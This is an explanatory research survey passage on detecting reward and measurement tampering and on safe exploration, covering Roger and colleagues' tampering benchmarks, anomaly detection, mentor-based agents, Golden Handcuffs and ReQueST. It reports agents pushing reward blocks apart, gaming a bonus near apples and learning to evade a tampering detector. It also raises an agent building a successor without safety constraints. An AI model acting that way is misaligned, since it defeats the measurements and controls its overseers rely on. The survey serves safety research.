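### Catching tampering from measurements that disagree

If the fence cameras put the robot at 95 metres and the satellite receivers put it at 115, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. A check could then stop the robot and call an engineer. Errors are harder to detect when all the measurements are false but agree with each other.

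In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues asked whether a language model's inner workings could reveal such cases. In their simplest dataset, each example is a short program with a "vault" that starts out holding a diamond. Lines written for a "protector" and a "robber" then change the vault. Three measurements test whether the vault's contents shine like a diamond, are as hard as a diamond, and include the word "Diamond" when printed. A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three tests, for example by leaving a hard rock behind and changing how the vault reports its contents.

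The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements from the program's text. It received 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, in which they sometimes did not. In 10 per cent of the untrusted examples, all three measurements were positive although the diamond was gone. The training data did not mark which examples these were.

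One of Roger and colleagues' detection methods uses failed tampering to look for successful tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise these inconsistent examples. They then applied it to examples where all the measurements were positive, hoping that successful tampering would produce internal activity similar to that of failed tampering.

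They scored each method by how often it rated a genuine success above a fake one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On the diamond programs, four methods clearly beat simple alternatives, although the paper's text and summary table differ on how close they came to a probe trained on the correct answers. On stories about an AI system that may deceive its auditors, the inconsistency probe did best but was far from perfect. It also helped on an artificial task about edited text. On a task about whether computer programs were correct, simple methods did better. Neither that task nor the edited-text task included failed tampering that left strong evidence behind, which may have put the probe at a disadvantage.

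Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering themselves instead of training a system to tamper. An agent that learns against a detector may find methods the detector misses, as happened when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against their tampering detector. But Roger and colleagues' detector judges a program from its text without running it, so a similar detector could in principle assess a plan before the agent carries it out. Safe exploration needs this advance assessment, because a warning after the robot has reached the road comes too late.

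A related approach looks for unusual causes inside a model and does not need measurements that disagree. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason why a model predicts good readings on examples without tampering. On a new example, a detector would test whether the same reason explains the prediction. The post calls this strategy a "vague hope".

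Later experiments have had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors on language models with deliberately built-in oddities. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked on every model and task. They concluded that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low but must improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures whether two examples depend on the same parts of a network's learned parameters. It flags an output whose causes don't resemble those behind any trusted example.

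All these detectors work only if the model's internal activity differs when the readings are false. A language model that can predict the effect of removing a diamond may well meet this condition. A delivery robot that learned by accident to bump the fence may not, because its policy may contain nothing about what the fence is for. Its internal activity on the road could then look much the same as on the site, and a sensor that doesn't depend on the fence would have a better chance of catching it.

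## Can caution or a human mentor replace a sensor-based check?

Designers could do without a sensor reading of danger by restricting how the agent explores. They could make the agent wary of anything it has not done before and leave new behaviour to a person, or use a simulator to teach it about accidents before it has a real one.

### Why trying everything ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that thorough enough exploration is dangerous in itself. An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in any computable world, it eventually does as well as the best policy could from its current position. This is a weak requirement, since an agent stuck at the bottom of a well meets it by doing the best that is possible there.

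Suppose the delivery robot pushes against a fence ten times, gains nothing, and never does it again. Some possible world matches everything the robot has experienced but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh push. The robot would do badly in that world, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to any action the robot keeps getting the chance to take, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying all of them. If one of those actions has even a small fixed chance of destroying the robot each time, repeating it will eventually destroy the robot.

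The theorem shows that, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent permanently loses every recognisable opportunity to cause it. An agent that can no longer destroy itself has usually lost most of its other abilities too, so Cohen and colleagues describe the outcome as destruction or incapacitation. They assume that the true world offers no way to earn near-maximal reward for ever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

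Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can return to any state from any other, but a robot crushed by a lorry cannot return to a working state. The theorem does not rule out more modest exploration. The robot can safely try a new route across the yard if it has good evidence that nothing there can do lasting harm, but that evidence usually comes from sensors.

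### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It normally takes the action its beliefs favour, but sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human operator, choose instead. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

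An approximation of Mentee, an agent that can ask a mentor for help, was tested on a grid of 100 squares, each with a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave −30 points on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7 per cent of steps and outperformed the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But the mentor protects only Mentee's exploration. If Mentee wrongly believes that a gap in a fence is harmless, it can drive through without asking.

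A mentor has an easier job than a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions. Blocking took hours of labelling even for simple Atari games. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that people may avoid a complicated route to disaster without being able to recognise it. For example, an operator who would never think of moving a fence might see nothing wrong when a robot nudges one. When supervisors can recognise danger, however, Cohen and colleagues consider blocking better because it interferes less.

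The agent also needs to generalise from the mentor's help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn if there were no danger, the rate of questions can fall to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for worlds with irreversible mistakes, where the agent transfers what it learns between similar states. Tampering could undermine this transfer. If a fence has moved to the far side of the road, the road may look to the robot's camera much like the yard, and the robot may apply in traffic what it learned in the yard.

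### Golden Handcuffs

Cohen and Hutter made the agent's own decisions more cautious by having it plan for the worst case among the world-models it finds most credible. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect more simply. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number. The agent then works as follows:

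1. It calculates the value of its best plan, which is a weighted average of the future rewards it expects.
2. If this value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
3. At random times, which become rarer, a mentor takes over for a longer stretch so that the agent can learn.
4. Otherwise, the agent follows its best plan.

Suppose *L* is 999 and the delivery robot's usual route earns an average of 0.8. Moving the fence promises a reward of 1 from then on, but the robot gives probability *p* to the possibility that it will bring −999 for ever. The value of moving the fence is

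(1 − *p*)·1 + *p*·(−999) = 1 − 1,000*p*.

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the scheme's value is 0, so the robot keeps to its usual route even though it gives the scheme a 99.9 per cent chance of working. It would move the fence only if *p* were below 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. If the worst possible reward were 0, the scheme would be worth 0.999 and the robot would move the fence. The mentor steps in only when every plan looks bad, for example if each carries at least a 0.2 per cent risk of a reward of −999 for ever.

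The robot has never received a negative reward, so its fear of one has to come from its initial beliefs. These give some probability to every computable world, and more to worlds with shorter descriptions. For any event that is easy to describe, some world behaves exactly like the real one until the event first happens, then gives a reward of −*L* forever. Until then, the robot's experience cannot count as evidence against that world. But a world where ordinary deliveries cause disaster becomes less probable with every safe delivery.

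This leads to the safety theorem. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event from the agent's history. If

*L* ≥ 2^(*K* + *C*),

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, the agent's own plan will never cause the event before a mentor does. Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, which is a great advantage over penalties for listed tricks. They do have to trust that no mentor will ever cause it. Once the event has happened, the protection weakens with each repetition, so a robot whose mentor often moves fence panels may eventually move them too.

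The other theorem limits regret, the reward an agent loses by doing worse than some benchmark. Over the first *T* steps, the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than the best mentor's grows only slightly faster than *T*^(2/3), so the share of such steps shrinks towards zero. The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs include the true world, that true rewards are never negative, and that the agent picks every mentor in the comparison often enough. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so it leaves out losses from earlier damage.

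### The price of caution

The mentors' workload shrinks very slowly. In the schedule used for the regret theorem, a mentor takes over at step *t* with probability *t*^(−1/3) and stays in control for ln *t* / (6(1 − *γ*)) steps, where *γ* is the discount factor. If *γ* is 0.99, then after a million steps a mentor takes over for about 230 steps at a time, and the agent acts alone for about 100 steps in between. Mentors are then in control about 70 per cent of the time. After a billion steps, which would take almost 32 years at one step per second, they are in control about 26 per cent of the time. Trusted software could do much of this work, but someone would first have to show that it was safe.

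More complicated events are also harder to protect against. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the *L* required, and the theoretical upper bound on the expected number of safety handovers rises in proportion to *L*. The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it may never achieve outcomes that require performing better than the mentor. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without its safety constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

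No computer can run the agent exactly, because the agent would have to weigh every possible program. Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested an approximation, so it is unknown whether any value of *L* would make a real robot safe without making it useless.

### What the agent's history leaves out

The safety theorem covers events that a program can recognise from the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. Pushing a fence panel may be such an event, because the history includes the robot's motor commands. The theorem may not cover the robot being on the road, because an undetected position error misleads this agent just as it misleads one rewarded for its beliefs. The predicted value then stays high, so no mentor takes over.

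Golden Handcuffs should work better against elaborate tampering than against a sensor error that the agent causes by doing something ordinary. Elaborate tampering usually involves an unusual series of actions, which the agent can recognise as new without relying on a sensor.

The mentor can be misled too. In the formal model, mentors choose their actions based on the same history as the agent. A remote operator who sees only the robot's reported position could steer it into traffic if that position is wrong, while someone standing beside it would not. A human mentor therefore adds the most protection when they can see the road themselves.

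### Judging accidents before they happen

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use human judgement earlier. Decoupled approval scores possible actions while the agent is already at work, but their method, ReQueST, collects judgements of imaginary behaviour before the agent acts:

1. A simulator learns from recordings of past behaviour how the world responds to actions.
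2. The method composes imaginary episodes. It looks for ones where the reward model is uncertain, ones with very high or very low predicted reward, and ones unlike any the person has already judged.
3. A person labels what happens as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns from the labels.
4. Once the person is satisfied, the agent plans its actions using the simulator and the reward model.

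Imaginary episodes with high predicted reward can expose reward hacking before it happens. In the main safety experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. Early on, the reward model wrongly predicted a higher reward for going past the goal than for stopping there, and labels on imaginary episodes corrected this error.

During training, the agent started in the corner farthest from the trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner, with the trap between it and the goal. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states without visiting any, and its agent never crashed. Two other methods could get feedback only on places the agent had visited, so they learned nothing about the trap, and their agents crashed 75 per cent of the time.

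The test suited ReQueST because Reddy and colleagues had deliberately put the trap where the other methods would rarely find it. When they tested from the original corner, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. A program stood in for the person, and the researchers supplied the rules of movement instead of having a simulator learn them.

### People, apples and movable blocks

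In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people and a learned simulator. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena with no walls. Twenty people explored the arena for a total of 160 hours to provide recordings for the simulator, and scoring imaginary clips took another 10 hours.

At best, a standard agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and all the remaining falls were mistakes by the people making the recordings. If it avoided at least 600 falls, it required at most about 17 minutes of human work per fall avoided. That work is worthwhile if a fall destroys a robot, but ReQueST's agent also collected fewer apples, averaging two compared with the standard agent's three.

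In another version, tampering was the unsafe behaviour. The arena delivered rewards through the distance between two movable blocks, as in REALab, and the agent was not supposed to touch them. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart and hardly did the task. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, though it sometimes touched the blocks in the smaller arenas.

The comparison is less direct than it looks because ReQueST's agent planned with its learned reward model, not the reward delivered by the blocks, so it had nothing to gain by moving them. People had also been told to give low scores whenever the agent got close to a block. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways that people cannot recognise.

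The agent gamed a part of the reward that no person had judged, a bonus the researchers had added for a sudden drop in predicted reward near an apple. Such a drop normally meant that the agent had eaten the apple, but the agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away to trigger the bonus, then looked back and did it again.

### Trusting the simulator

ReQueST's simulator has to predict accurately what would happen if the agent did things it has never done. In the block experiment, the simulator generated blocks in arbitrary places if none were visible at the start, so Rahtz and colleagues had to choose starting positions with blocks in view. It also did not stay accurate long enough to test the finished agent. The researchers chose some settings by running agents in the actual arena, which with a real robot would risk the unsafe behavior the simulator is meant to avoid.

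Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, try to reduce the human effort and computation that ReQueST needs. In their method, DROPJ, a person plays for a few minutes inside the learned simulator, where they can cause accidents. A person then compares pairs of clips from this play and says whether safety was the reason for each preference, so that the reward model can give safety-based preferences more weight. In driving games with real users, producing clips this way took much less computation. The safety reasons could make the agent safer, but sometimes they reduced its performance or made it less safe in another way.

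A person who deliberately drives into a simulated fence might discover that it moves, but only if the simulator has learned that the fence can move. The recordings it learns from may contain no such collision if the drivers were careful. Even if the simulator models the collision correctly, a short clip that starts afterward would show a robot driving safely inside a fence, and a person could easily label it as good.

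Careful recordings worked well at the edge of the arena. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an accident, the agent's safety did not change significantly. But people can see an edge coming and mark the approach as dangerous. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe state is very close to one in which the cup is broken.
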